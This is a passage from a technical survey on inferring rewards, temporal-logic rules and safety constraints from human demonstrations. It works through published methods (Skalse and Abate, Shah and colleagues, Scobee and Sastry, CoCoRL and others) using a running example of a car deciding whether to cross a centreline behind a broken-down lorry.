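A behavioural model may be useful without being exactly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out how far an expert can depart from the assumed model before the learner infers the wrong reward, given unlimited data. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model finds a reward function with the right optimal policies if and only if the expert takes every action occasionally and the best action most often. This condition is close to the modest assumption above. A learner that assumes perfect optimality does not tolerate such departures. If the learner must also rank all the other policies correctly, the Boltzmann model still works when β is wrong, but not when the expert departs from the model in any other way.

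A wrong β does no harm here because there is more data, although it decided the result after a single crossing. A driver with a β of 0.25 who follows the strict rule crosses behind 27% of stopped vehicles and waits behind the other 73%. A learner that wrongly assumes a β of 1 treats each crossing as strong evidence for the exception, but it treats each wait as equally strong evidence for the strict rule, and there are more waits. If the learner can infer any penalty instead of choosing between two candidates, it will infer that crossing is worse than waiting by 1 unit, not 4. That penalty still favours waiting, but if engineers then add a reward of 2 for getting past the lorry, the car will cross where the driver would rather have waited.

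Mistakes about the discount factor γ or the transition function T are more serious. In the previous section, planning with a shaped reward and the wrong γ sent a car to the wrong side of the road. The same can happen if the learner misjudges the expert's γ, and published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the resulting error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically. They prove that if the assumed γ or T is even slightly wrong, the learner cannot guarantee an error below 0.5.

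Small errors in the recorded behaviour can be just as bad. With β at 1, a driver who prefers crossing by 0.01 units crosses 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers waiting by the same amount crosses 49.75% of the time. A learner would need tens of thousands of trips to tell these opposite preferences apart. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann model, can rule out such reversals. Their measure of error ignores the size of the rewards, so it rates this reversal as the largest possible error even though neither driver would lose much by making the wrong choice.

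These theorems describe the worst case over a very wide range of reward functions, so engineers who can narrow the range in advance may do better. Skalse and Abate also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors but more accurate models reduced them.

People sometimes choose a worse action more often than the best one. Steinhardt and Evans describe another Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes the same effort on any day, and the reward for finishing shrinks slightly each day, so she should either start at once or not write it at all. She waits until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumes noisy optimality assigns a high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally writes it, the learner attributes all her behaviour to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly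 where it started. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting, the human tendency to give immediate effort too much weight, never assigns a high probability to the paper being worth so little to her. Similarly, a nervous driver who keeps putting off overtaking looks like one who respects the line.

### Experts who are unskilled or still learning

A single β poorly describes a group of drivers who differ in skill. Methods that fit a separate β to each driver still tend to give high rewards to whatever the drivers do often. If most of them drive close to the edge of the road out of habit, the inferred goal includes driving close to the edge.

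*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with limits. For each demonstrator, engineers declare how far that person's expected total reward can fall short of the best possible. The learner then keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Suppose a driver always crosses, and under the strict rule, crossing is again 4 units worse than waiting. The learner rejects the strict rule if the declared limit is 3 units and keeps it if the limit is 5. The engineers' estimate of the driver's skill matters as much as β did, and if they declare too tight a limit, they may exclude the true reward. The theorems assume that the declared limits are not too tight.

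Each demonstrator adds constraints, as each new environment did in the previous section. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator always rules out some of the remaining reward functions if the demonstrator's limit is small enough relative to the time spent doing things that nobody has demonstrated. For example, if earlier drivers covered 40 combinations of state and action, and a new driver spends a fifth of the time on others, a limit below 0.005 is enough when the rewards of all combinations add up to 1.

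The learner can recover the reward functions that would justify an optimal expert's behaviour even if no demonstrator comes close to optimal, provided that the demonstrators fail in enough different ways and are about as bad as the engineers declared. It can reject a wrong reward function if that function puts some demonstrator further behind the best than the declared limit allows. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error while the error of their own method goes to zero. Their method still needs another criterion for choosing among the remaining reward functions, which always include the constant reward.

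Some demonstrators improve while they are being recorded. A new driver may wait behind every lorry in the first month, then pass most of them in the second after learning to judge gaps. A learning algorithm that assumes a fixed policy will average the two months and infer that the driver is nearly indifferent between waiting and passing.

In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated demonstrators who were still learning, using a grid of 25 squares and 25 candidate reward functions. The inference algorithm started by giving each candidate a probability of 4%. When it modeled the demonstrator as a fixed Boltzmann expert, the true reward function's probability had barely risen above 4% after 181 trajectories. The early trajectories were the most misleading, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.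 When the algorithm modeled the demonstrator as still learning, it usually did well, even if it had the details of the learning process wrong.

A demonstrator who is still learning can reveal more than an expert. In one of Giles and Chan's examples, a person chooses between two buttons that each deliver an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples. Giles and Chan also used potential shaping to build four reward functions under which a fixed Boltzmann expert would behave identically. The learner could identify the right one from a beginner's changes in behaviour. In the centreline example, a new driver's behaviour after their first frightening overtake may be more informative than years of an experienced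 driver's routine.

### Experts who teach

An expert who knows that someone is watching may act differently. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) models a teacher who considers what an observer will infer. The teacher chooses demonstration D with probability proportional to P(R|D)^α, where P(R|D) is the probability that an observer who assumes ordinary Boltzmann behaviour would assign to the true reward R after seeing D. A larger α makes the teacher favour informative demonstrations more strongly.

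Ho and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments with 60 participants each. In the first, participants moved to one of three goals on a grid. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the other half earned a bonus based on how well a partner who watched them did afterwards. The researchers counted how often participants took a route that distinguished their goal from the others, in three attempts at each of two goals. Participants who were teaching took such a route an average of 1.82 times out of three, and those who were only doing the task took one 1.05 times.

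In the second experiment, the grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points. Participants knew which colours were safe. Those who were teaching went out of their way to walk on safe colours and often looped back over them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those who were not teaching.

A driving instructor might similarly drift over a broken line and back a few times on an empty road to show a pupil that crossing is allowed. To a learner that assumes ordinary driving, the instructor seems to like crossing the line or to have a very low β. Yet when Ho and colleagues gave the recordings to a standard IRL algorithm, it inferred the rewards more accurately from the teachers. They had barred the algorithm from giving coloured tiles a positive reward, so it could not conclude that people enjoyed walking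 on them.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, find that telling a learner how teachers behave differently can backfire. In their example, a robot watches someone walk along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person who is just walking uses the grass half the time, but a teacher always uses it to show that it is allowed. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes ordinary walking gives a probability of one third that the grass is allowed, while one that assumes teaching concludes that it is forbidden. By the same reasoning, a learner that mistakes an ordinary driver for an instructor would infer that crossing is banned when the driver was only waiting out of caution.

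Milli and Dragan prove that it is safer for a robot to assume that a demonstrator is behaving ordinarily than that they are teaching, because mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person is never worse than the opposite mistake. A robot that assumes ordinary behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person, because the teacher is trying to help that kind of robot. With an ordinary person, it does at least as well as a robot that expects a teacher, because its assumption is correct.

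In theory, a robot programmed to assume that people are teaching should still do better than the other robot when they are. Milli and Dragan tested this on the data from the coloured tiles. Even with participants who were trying to teach, the robot that assumed teaching did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of those participants. In simulations, this mixture lowered the robot's accuracy to 90%, which was too small a drop to explain the result, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

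A more accurate model of people would not necessarily help the learner infer the right rule. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small numerical example, which can be adapted to drivers. Three drivers follow the strict rule; two of them wait behind a lorry and one edges out to look. Six follow the rule with an exception; two of them edge out and four cross. One model of drivers matches these frequencies exactly. Another is wrong only about the drivers with the exception, predicting that two thirds of them edge out and one third cross. The accurate model gives the recorded behaviour four times the probability that the other does. But if the learner starts with even odds on the two rules and sees a driver edge out, the accurate model leaves the odds even, while the inaccurate one gives the exception a probability of two thirds. This is the true proportion, since two of the three drivers who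 edge out follow the rule with the exception. The inaccurate model's error happens to offset the learner's mistaken belief that the two rules are equally common.

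## Inferring written rules from demonstrations

So far the learner has only had to choose between two rules that someone had already written down, a strict centreline rule and a rule with an exception. A learner can also search for the rule among thousands or millions of temporal-logic formulas. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes an alternative in which people state the rule directly, for instance in structured English that software turns into a formula.

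### Tasks that depend on history

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot on a grid that must reach a charging tile without touching lava. If it steps in water on the way, it must visit a drying tile before it charges. As with the rule about signalling before crossing, what the robot may do depends on what has already happened.

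A reward could express this rule if the state included a "wet" flag. But as Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, nobody knows which flags a task needs while the learner is still inferring the task. Storing the whole history instead makes the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the trip.

Numerical rewards can fail even when history doesn't matter. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues left out the water and used maximum-entropy IRL to infer a reward for reaching a charger and avoiding lava. On the original grid, the reward led the robot safely to a charger. When they removed one charging tile, the same reward made a path through the lava worth more than the safe path. The rule "never touch lava" means the same thing on both grids. Formulas are also easy to combine, since a robot following two rules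 has to satisfy both formulas, whereas adding two rewards requires deciding how much each is worth.

### A template for the rules

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, so a learner needs some way to narrow the search. Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), consider only formulas that join three types of clause with "and":

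G τ (τ is always true),

π → F ω (if condition π holds, subtask ω must eventually be complete),

π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁) (if condition π₁ holds, subtask ω₂ must wait until ω₁ is complete).

For a driver, the clauses could be "never collide", "reach the destination" and "don't pull out before signalling". Engineers supply the propositions and a way to read their truth values off the recording, so the learner only has to decide which clauses belong in the formula. For a dinner table with eight pieces to place and a centrepiece to avoid, there are 37 possible clauses: one "always" clause, eight "eventually" clauses and 28 ordering clauses, one for each pair of pieces.

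The prior includes each "always" and "eventually" clause with probability 0.8. The learner can't also pick each pairwise ordering independently, because it might then require the fork before the spoon, the spoon before the knife and the knife before the fork. Shah and colleagues therefore tried three priors over whole orderings. The single-chain prior puts all the pieces in one sequence, with every sequence equally likely. The sets-of-chains prior shuffles the pieces and cuts the sequence after each piece with probability 0.3, so that order matters only within each part. The forest prior allows branches, so the plate may have to come before both the bowl and the mug, which can go down in either order. It also favours longer chains than the sets-of-chains prior does.

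Even the single-chain prior allows about 20 million formulas for the dinner table. The learner draws 10,000 samples with a method that visits formulas in proportion to their probability, instead of scoring them all. The result is a belief over specifications, which a robot can later use for planning.

### Why the stricter formula wins

Shah and colleagues had no model of how their demonstrators would behave, so they scored each formula by its number of clauses. N clauses can be true or false in 2ᴺ combinations, and only one combination makes them all true. If every combination is equally likely, a demonstration satisfies the formula by luck with probability 1/2ᴺ. A demonstration that satisfies two formulas, with N₁ and N₂ clauses, therefore favours the first by

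2^(N₁ − N₂) to 1.

Each extra clause that a demonstration satisfies doubles the odds of the candidate rule containing it. The idea comes from the size principle in research on how people learn concepts. A narrow hypothesis that keeps fitting the data becomes more likely relative to a broad one, because the repeated fit would be an increasingly unlikely coincidence if the broad one were true.

Suppose the available clauses are "never collide", "reach the destination" and "never cross a solid line". Five drivers meet no obstructions, and none of them crosses a solid line. All five trips satisfy both the formula with all three clauses and the one that omits the last. Each trip doubles the odds in favour of the stricter formula, so together they favour it by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. The prior raises this to 128 to 1, because it makes a clause four times as likely to be included as left out.

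The sixth driver comes up behind a broken-down lorry, waits for a gap and crosses. This trip satisfies the two-clause formula but violates the three-clause one. Shah and colleagues wanted one failure to cancel four successes, so they set the penalty ε to 4 × log 2 × the number of available clauses. With three clauses, ε is about 8.3. This value makes sense only if it is subtracted from the log-likelihood. If it were the score for a violation, the three-clause formula would score higher when drivers broke it (8.3) than when they satisfied it (8). In the peer reviews NIPS published in 2018, one reviewer asked for a clearer account of how the ratio serves as a likelihood.

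Treated as a logarithm, the penalty divides the stricter formula's likelihood by 4,096 (8⁴), while the looser formula's likelihood grows by its usual factor of 4. Before priors are applied, the odds go from 32 to 1 for the prohibition to 512 to 1 against it. It would take nine more trips without a crossing to bring the odds back to even. Because the learner has no clause for "never cross unless something blocks the lane", it now favors the formula in which solid lines mean nothing.

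*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to demonstrations that someone has labelled unacceptable. A formula now also incurs the penalty if it accepts a bad demonstration. Suppose a seventh driver pulls out in front of an oncoming car, which has to brake hard, and an instructor labels the trip unacceptable. The two-clause formula accepts this trip, since nobody collided and the driver arrived. The odds swing back to about 9 to 1 in favour of never crossing, although neither formula fits both the good crossing and the bad one.

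Some preference for strictness is necessary. Shah and colleagues also used simulated trips to four places in a fixed order to test a likelihood that gives every satisfied formula the same score. This likelihood left more of the probability on simple formulas that all the trips satisfied but that described little of the task.

### Setting a dinner table

Shah and colleagues tested the method on 71 demonstrations recorded from six people, using a motion-capture system to track the pieces and the participants' wrists. The true specification required participants to keep their wrists away from the centrepiece, place every piece the meal called for, and put down the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl.

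The researchers measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of clauses in both the inferred and true formulas divided by the number in at least one of them. With the sets-of-chains prior, the true formula was among the five most probable in every case. With the forest prior, the learner added orderings that the task did not require. Given all 71 demonstrations, its most probable formula had one extra rule, which only four demonstrations had broken: the fork must go down before the spoon.

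The true formula has 12 clauses, so the formula with the extra fork rule scores 12/13, or 0.92. The index penalises every wrong clause equally, however much it matters. Shah and colleagues say such extra orderings over-constrain the task without causing incorrect behaviour. This is reasonable for a robot that has both a fork and a spoon within reach, but an extra "never cross" rule could leave a car stuck behind a lorry.

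The published likelihood doesn't settle why the fork rule was kept, though the preference for stricter formulas seems the obvious explanation. If the penalty applies to the logarithm, the four violations lower the rule's score far more than the other 67 demonstrations could raise it, and the rule should have been rejected. If the printed value of ε, about 103 for this task, goes directly into the ratio, the fork rule is favored by about 2⁴⁶ to 1, but violations would then raise the likelihood of short formulas.

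Unneeded clauses also appeared when Shah and colleagues applied the method to 24 simulated air-combat exercises, which an expert had labelled as achieving or failing three objectives. One objective was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft, but the inferred formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons. Releasing weapons had nothing to do with the objective but often happened in exercises that achieved it. On exercises it had not seen, the learner with the sets-of-chains prior scored between 0.67 and 0.88 on an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, while neural networks scored between 0.48 and 0.53.

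### Allowing for what happens by chance

Counting clauses ignores how hard each clause is to satisfy. "Never hit a pedestrian" doubles a formula's score on every motorway trip, even if there are no pedestrians to hit. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues instead compare the demonstrator with someone who acts at random. Let p be the proportion of demonstrations that satisfy a formula, and q the probability that random actions would satisfy it. They choose the maximum-entropy distribution over trips that has the success rate p. For n demonstrations, a formula's score is then approximately

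exp(n[p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]).

If random driving always satisfies the formula, p and q are both 1, so the score stays at 1 however many trips the learner sees. If all the demonstrations satisfy a formula that random actions satisfy with probability 1/2ᴺ, each demonstration multiplies the score by 2ᴺ. Shah and colleagues' score for successes is therefore the special case in which random actions have an independent one-in-two chance of satisfying each clause.

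The two methods treat failures differently. Suppose random driving satisfies the two-clause formula a quarter of the time and the three-clause formula an eighth of the time. After five trips without a crossing, the stricter formula again leads by 32 to 1. After the sixth driver crosses, p falls to 5/6 for the stricter formula, and the looser one leads by about 1.6 to 1. Under Shah and colleagues' penalty, it leads by 512 to 1. The learner estimates from the recordings how often the demonstrator fails, so it can keep the prohibition as a plausible rule and treat the crossing as a lapse.

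Replacing a formula with its opposite changes p to 1 − p and q to 1 − q, which leaves the score unchanged. This is the same problem as Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed driver. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues solve it by assuming that the demonstrator does at least as well as random actions would.

For the robot that must not charge while wet, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gave the learner the charging and lava rules, five demonstrations and 930 candidate formulas. It found the drying rule in about 95 seconds. They sped up the search by proving that, among nested formulas that accept the same demonstrations, the strictest always scores highest. The learner's answer therefore depends heavily on the list of candidates. If the list contained every possible formula, the highest-scoring one would accept only the demonstrations.

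### Demonstrators who fail

The maximum-entropy score, like maximum-entropy IRL, is unreliable when outcomes are partly random. If wind can push the robot sideways, the model assumes the robot chooses its actions as if it knew how the wind would blow, so it doesn't predict that the robot will correct its course after slipping. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia replace maximum entropy with maximum causal entropy, in which each choice depends only on what has happened so far. To keep the calculation manageable, they store the possible histories in a compact diagram whose size grows in proportion to the length of the trip.

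A learner can then infer a rule from a failed attempt. In their example, a robot heads for a yellow tile and the wind pushes it off course, so it never completes the task. Its choices still suggest that it meant to reach yellow and avoid red. Similarly, a driver who pulls out, sees the oncoming car speed up and drops back has shown that they were willing to cross, even though they never passed the lorry. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) uses the same model to score each candidate task by how surprising the demonstrations would be if that were the intended task.

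An earlier experiment shows that a learner can infer the wrong rule if it ignores actions. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, simulated an agent that kept trying to reach a good state, with a 1% chance of success at each attempt. They searched for short formulas that the agent violated less than random behaviour would. When the search used only the states, 18 of 20 runs favoured a formula that no behaviour can satisfy. All 20 runs returned the true formula, "always good", among their best candidates when the search also used the actions.

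In the second test, a cleaning robot was meant to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. The search never returned the formula for this rule among its best candidates. The search ranked shorter formulas higher, and "the room is always clean" and "the room is clean again and again" were shorter and led to exactly the same behaviour. This is reward ambiguity with logical formulas in place of reward functions.

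### Faulty recordings and known safety rules

Sensors sometimes record a correct demonstration wrongly. A camera might show a car over the line for one frame when the car never left its lane. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) presents a method that lets engineers state how many true-or-false values in each recording could be wrong. The learner lists every version of the recording within that limit, and a formula fits a good demonstration if at least one version satisfies it. The learner looks for the shortest formula that fits most of the recordings.

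This tolerance can also make a deliberate crossing look like an error. If one value may be wrong, "never cross" still fits a recording in which the car is over the line for only one frame, but not one in which it is over the line for three.

In one of Fahim and colleagues' tests, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of four versions, their method returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied". This reverses the rule and leaves out the temperature, so a controller could satisfy it by never turning the air conditioning on. Across ten tests with various rules and errors, the method never returned the exact formula, though it generally came closer than an existing method that assumes the recordings contain no errors.

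*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) infers an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions that tracks progress through a task. The algorithm arranges the recorded sequences of observations in a tree and merges similar states, so the automaton also accepts sequences that nobody demonstrated. From the five demonstrations of the robot that must not charge while wet, it learned in under 0.01 seconds that a wet robot must dry off before charging. It also learned that the robot must reach the charger exactly one step after leaving the drying tile, because every demonstration that used the drying tile happened to do so. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoided this accidental rule because their candidate formulas had no operator for "at the next step".

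When Watanabe and colleagues let the algorithm merge states more freely, the automaton kept only the rule that the robot must reach a charger and lost the rules about lava and water. They solve this by supplying a safety formula in advance and merging two states only if both represent the same progress through that formula. They prove that the finished automaton never accepts an unsafe sequence, provided that no demonstration violates the safety formula. Engineers who supply "never cross a solid line" therefore can't also supply the recording of the driver who crossed one to pass the lorry.

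### Choosing the vocabulary

All of these methods start from propositions that engineers chose, and *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) still assumes a fixed vocabulary. The example of the seven drivers shows how much this choice can affect what the learner infers. Suppose the engineers replace "crosses a solid line" with "crosses a solid line when nothing blocks the lane or the oncoming lane isn't clear". All six acceptable trips satisfy the new prohibition, and the seventh violates it. Shah and colleagues' likelihood favors the formula with this prohibition over the two-clause formula by about 300,000 to 1. The learner finds the right exception immediately only because the engineers had already worked it out and included it in the proposition.

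Engineers could instead add many propositions and use the data to select the relevant ones, but a larger vocabulary brings in more accidental rules. If every crossing happened by day, "never cross at night" doubles a formula's score with each acceptable trip, just as the intended rule does. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' likelihood removes some of these accidental rules. If all the trips took place by day, random driving would satisfy "never cross at night" too, so adding the clause would not raise a formula's score. The likelihood would not remove an accidental rule that random driving often breaks.

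A learner can also build part of the vocabulary itself. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) creates candidate propositions by clustering features of the demonstrations, such as the relative positions of objects. It looks for relations that hold while objects are still and excludes those that occur only during movement. That works for a relation like a cup resting on a table, but a similar method might miss a car crossing a line.

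Other methods learn terms for describing the scene but still need people to supply the terms for the goal. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) uses pretrained vision-language models to learn new propositions, but the initial set must already include everything needed to state the goals. In *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025), the learner can add propositions about things that change during the task, but people provide the propositions for goals and fixed properties. A car built this way might learn to recognise a blocked lane, but someone would have to tell it that solid and broken lines are different.

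*LATMOS* (2025) learns from raw observations of successful demonstrations, without predefined propositions. It generates its own negative examples and represents progress through the task as a point in a continuous space. Engineers can use the trained model to check whether a new drive fits the task, but it has no written clause they could read to see whether it learned an exception for obstructions.

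## Inferring prohibitions from what experts avoid

Engineers often know an expert's goal but not the rules that limit how the expert pursues it. For example, drivers usually want to arrive soon. If a driver waits ten minutes behind a broken-down lorry with an empty lane alongside, a learner given this goal can infer that something probably forbids using the lane. Constraint inference, also called inverse constraint learning, takes the reward function as given and searches for prohibitions that explain why experts passed up behaviour with higher reward.

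### Which prohibitions the demonstrations support

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the maximum-entropy model, in which a trip's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. A ban C makes some trips impossible. Each trip τ that respects the ban then has the probability

P(τ|C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C),

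where Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the trips that C allows. A trip that breaks the ban has probability zero.

A ban removes some trips, which makes the normalising constant Z(C) smaller and the remaining trips more probable. If a fraction q of unconstrained trips would have broken the ban, then N demonstrations that all respect it give a likelihood ratio of (1/(1 − q))ᴺ to 1 in favour of the ban. The best-supported ban is the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstration.

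Suppose four routes to town are equally good, and one requires crossing a solid line. Ten recorded trips all use the other three. If crossing were allowed, each trip would have a three in four chance of using one of those three routes, so the ten trips are (4/3)¹⁰, or about 18, times as likely if crossing is banned.

Avoiding something is evidence of a prohibition only to the extent that the expert would have been likely to do it if it were allowed. Suppose the fourth route is also a long detour, 5 units worse than the others. Its weight relative to each of them is e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, so hardly anyone would take it even if crossing were allowed. The same ten trips then favour a ban by only 1.02 to 1, and it would take about 1,280 trips to reach 18 to 1. If the route were instead a short cut, 1 unit better than the others, ten trips would favour a ban by about 630 to 1.

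The likelihood that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use for temporal-logic formulas does not account for this difference. It compares the demonstrator with someone who acts at random, and a random driver takes each route a quarter of the time. The odds are therefore 18 to 1 both when the fourth route is a detour and when it is a short cut.

Scobee and Sastry tested their learner on 100 simulated trips across a grid of 81 squares, from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The rules included a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, but the learner never found it because nobody heading for that goal would make such a move. Missing the ban does no harm on this task, but a robot with a goal in the top-left corner would break it at once.

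### Building up a set of bans

If the learner could ban any combination of states and actions, the highest-scoring choice would be to ban everything the experts did not do. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider only bans on a single state, action or feature, and add them one at a time. At each step, their algorithm adds the ban that removes the most remaining probability without excluding a demonstration. This greedy search may miss the best combination, but they prove a limit on how much it loses. After i steps, its bans remove at least

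1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ

of the probability that the best set of i bans would remove. The fraction is 75% for two bans and never falls below 63%.

The algorithm stops adding bans when another one would bring the predicted trips closer to the recorded ones by less than a threshold set by the engineer. A low threshold makes false bans more likely. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the recordings closely, but many of the inferred bans were wrong.

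Scobee and Sastry also divided a floor into one-foot squares and recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on it. They had already inferred a reward function from people crossing the empty floor, so the algorithm only had to find what had changed. It correctly placed an obstacle in the middle but banned three free squares. It also missed some of the obstacle's squares, though the bans it did find made people unlikely to reach them. A lower threshold would have caught more of the obstacle but might have added more false bans.

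A learner has to predict where other actions would have led to know what an expert gave up. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, train a dynamics model on the expert's recordings alone, then change the expert's controls slightly for a few steps and simulate the result. If the altered behaviour would earn more reward, including the reward from what could follow, the learner treats it as probably forbidden. This relies on the lemma that if the expert's behaviour is the best the constraints allow, anything that earns more must break a constraint.

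In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the new method's inferred forbidden regions and the true ones averaged 0.707 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best competing method scored 0.425, even though it also had recordings of worse behaviour that might include violations. Routes planned with the new method's maps still spent 4% to 9% of their time in forbidden regions, compared with 14% to 21% for the competing method. The planner caused some of these violations, since it cut across corners of forbidden regions even when it had the true map.

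The lemma holds only if the expert is optimal and the reward function is right. If the driver behind the lorry failed to notice a gap, the learner will wrongly infer that crossing is forbidden, because crossing would have earned more reward. It will make the same mistake about a driver who was in no hurry.

### What a single violation does

In Scobee and Sastry's model, one recorded crossing reduces the likelihood of "never cross a solid line" to zero, even if ten thousand drivers wait behind lorries, and no amount of further waiting can restore it. This is true whether the driver crossed on purpose, slipped, or never crossed and was misrecorded by a faulty camera. The model is much harsher than the Boltzmann model with β at 1, where a driver who follows the strict rule still crosses 1.8% of the time.

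Scobee and Sastry warn that the learner may then infer less restrictive constraints. The result depends on the vocabulary, as it does with temporal-logic formulas, and a learner whose only relevant feature is being over the line fails to infer the rule at all. Scobee and Sastry suggest allowing for constraints that experts occasionally break, which methods for soft constraints try to do.

### A prohibition or a penalty

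Constraint inference takes the reward function as given because a learner cannot recover both the reward and the constraints from one task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two routes. The shorter one passes through a certain place and earns a reward of 10, while the longer one avoids the place and earns 9. An expert who always takes the longer route may be obeying a ban on the place, or may dislike it enough to give up 1 unit of reward. A penalty of 1.5 for passing through the place would explain the choice just as well as a ban would.

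The two explanations lead to different behaviour when the rewards change. If roadworks reduce the longer route's reward to 8, a learner that inferred the ban still takes the longer route, but one that inferred the penalty switches to the shorter route, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty. Similarly, a car that inferred a penalty instead of a ban would cross a solid line whenever the delay was long enough.

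Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the problem is general. They study constraints that limit the average amount of some quantity, and experts who get a bonus for varied behaviour, such as the entropy bonus described earlier. Any such expert behaves exactly like one who has no constraint but loses a fixed amount of reward for each unit of that quantity.

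One of their examples can be adapted to a delivery driver who chooses between an ordinary road worth 0 and a toll road worth 2. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the driver would use the toll road on 88% of trips, but the employer allows at most 75%, so the driver uses it on exactly 75%. A driver with no limit who valued the toll road at 1.10 would also use it on 75% of trips, as would any driver under the limit who valued it at more than 1.10. If the employer lifts the limit, the driver who values the toll road at 2 goes up to 88%, while the one who values it at 1.10 stays at 75%.

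Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the constraints and infers the reward. They show that even then, the inferred reward is reliable under every possible limit and slightly different dynamics only if the learner has determined it up to an added constant. One task isn't enough for this unless engineers restrict the possible rewards. Restricting them to weighted sums of features is sufficient, provided that no combination of the features could be mistaken for potential shaping or for the cost that the constraint limits.

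### Prohibitions that several tasks share

A person making toast and a person washing up have different goals, but neither should break the plates. Kim, Swamy and colleagues use this example in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), where they infer one constraint from experts doing several tasks with known rewards.

They describe the inference as a game between two players. The policy player finds the behaviour that earns the most reward under the current constraint. The constraint player then picks the constraint that penalises this behaviour most heavily relative to the expert's, and the game repeats. For a single task, they prove that enough rounds produce at least one constraint under which a trained policy earns at least as much as the expert and violates the true constraint by at most a margin that shrinks towards zero.

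This guarantee provides little information about other tasks. The constraint player tends to ban everything the expert left untouched when it learns from only one task. Adding more tasks helps because a constraint must then suit all the experts at once, so it can't ban a place that any of them visits safely.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. The ten tasks had different routes through the maze. A learner trained on one task inferred extra walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate learners and combining their maps did not help, because each map contained its own extra walls. A learner trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

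Recovering a constraint exactly takes far more. Kim and colleagues' proof requires as many distinct experts as there are combinations of state and action, or 100 experts for a grid of 25 squares and four moves. Each expert must be optimal and able to get more reward by breaking the constraint. Experts who have no reason to break a rule don't help to locate it, just as drivers who ignore a long detour reveal little about whether it is forbidden.

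Engineers can get a weaker guarantee from fewer training tasks. If the tasks in training and in later use come from the same distribution, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. But this guarantee covers average performance, so the car could still break the rule badly on an unusual journey. The experts must also be subject to the same constraint. If one of them is an ambulance driver with permission to cross solid lines, the learner has to drop the ban for everybody.

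### Experts whose goals are unknown

A recording of a car turning left doesn't show where the driver was going or how much of a hurry they were in. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL, a method that needs neither piece of information. It assumes that every demonstrator is safe and that each constraint limits a weighted sum of known features, averaged over trips.

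Suppose one driver averages 2 seconds a trip driving over solid lines and 10 seconds too close to the car ahead, while another averages 6 and 2. If both drivers satisfy every constraint, so does a driver who averages 4 and 6, halfway between them. CoCoRL treats as safe any policy whose averages are a mixture of the demonstrators' averages, and looks for the best such policy for a new task.

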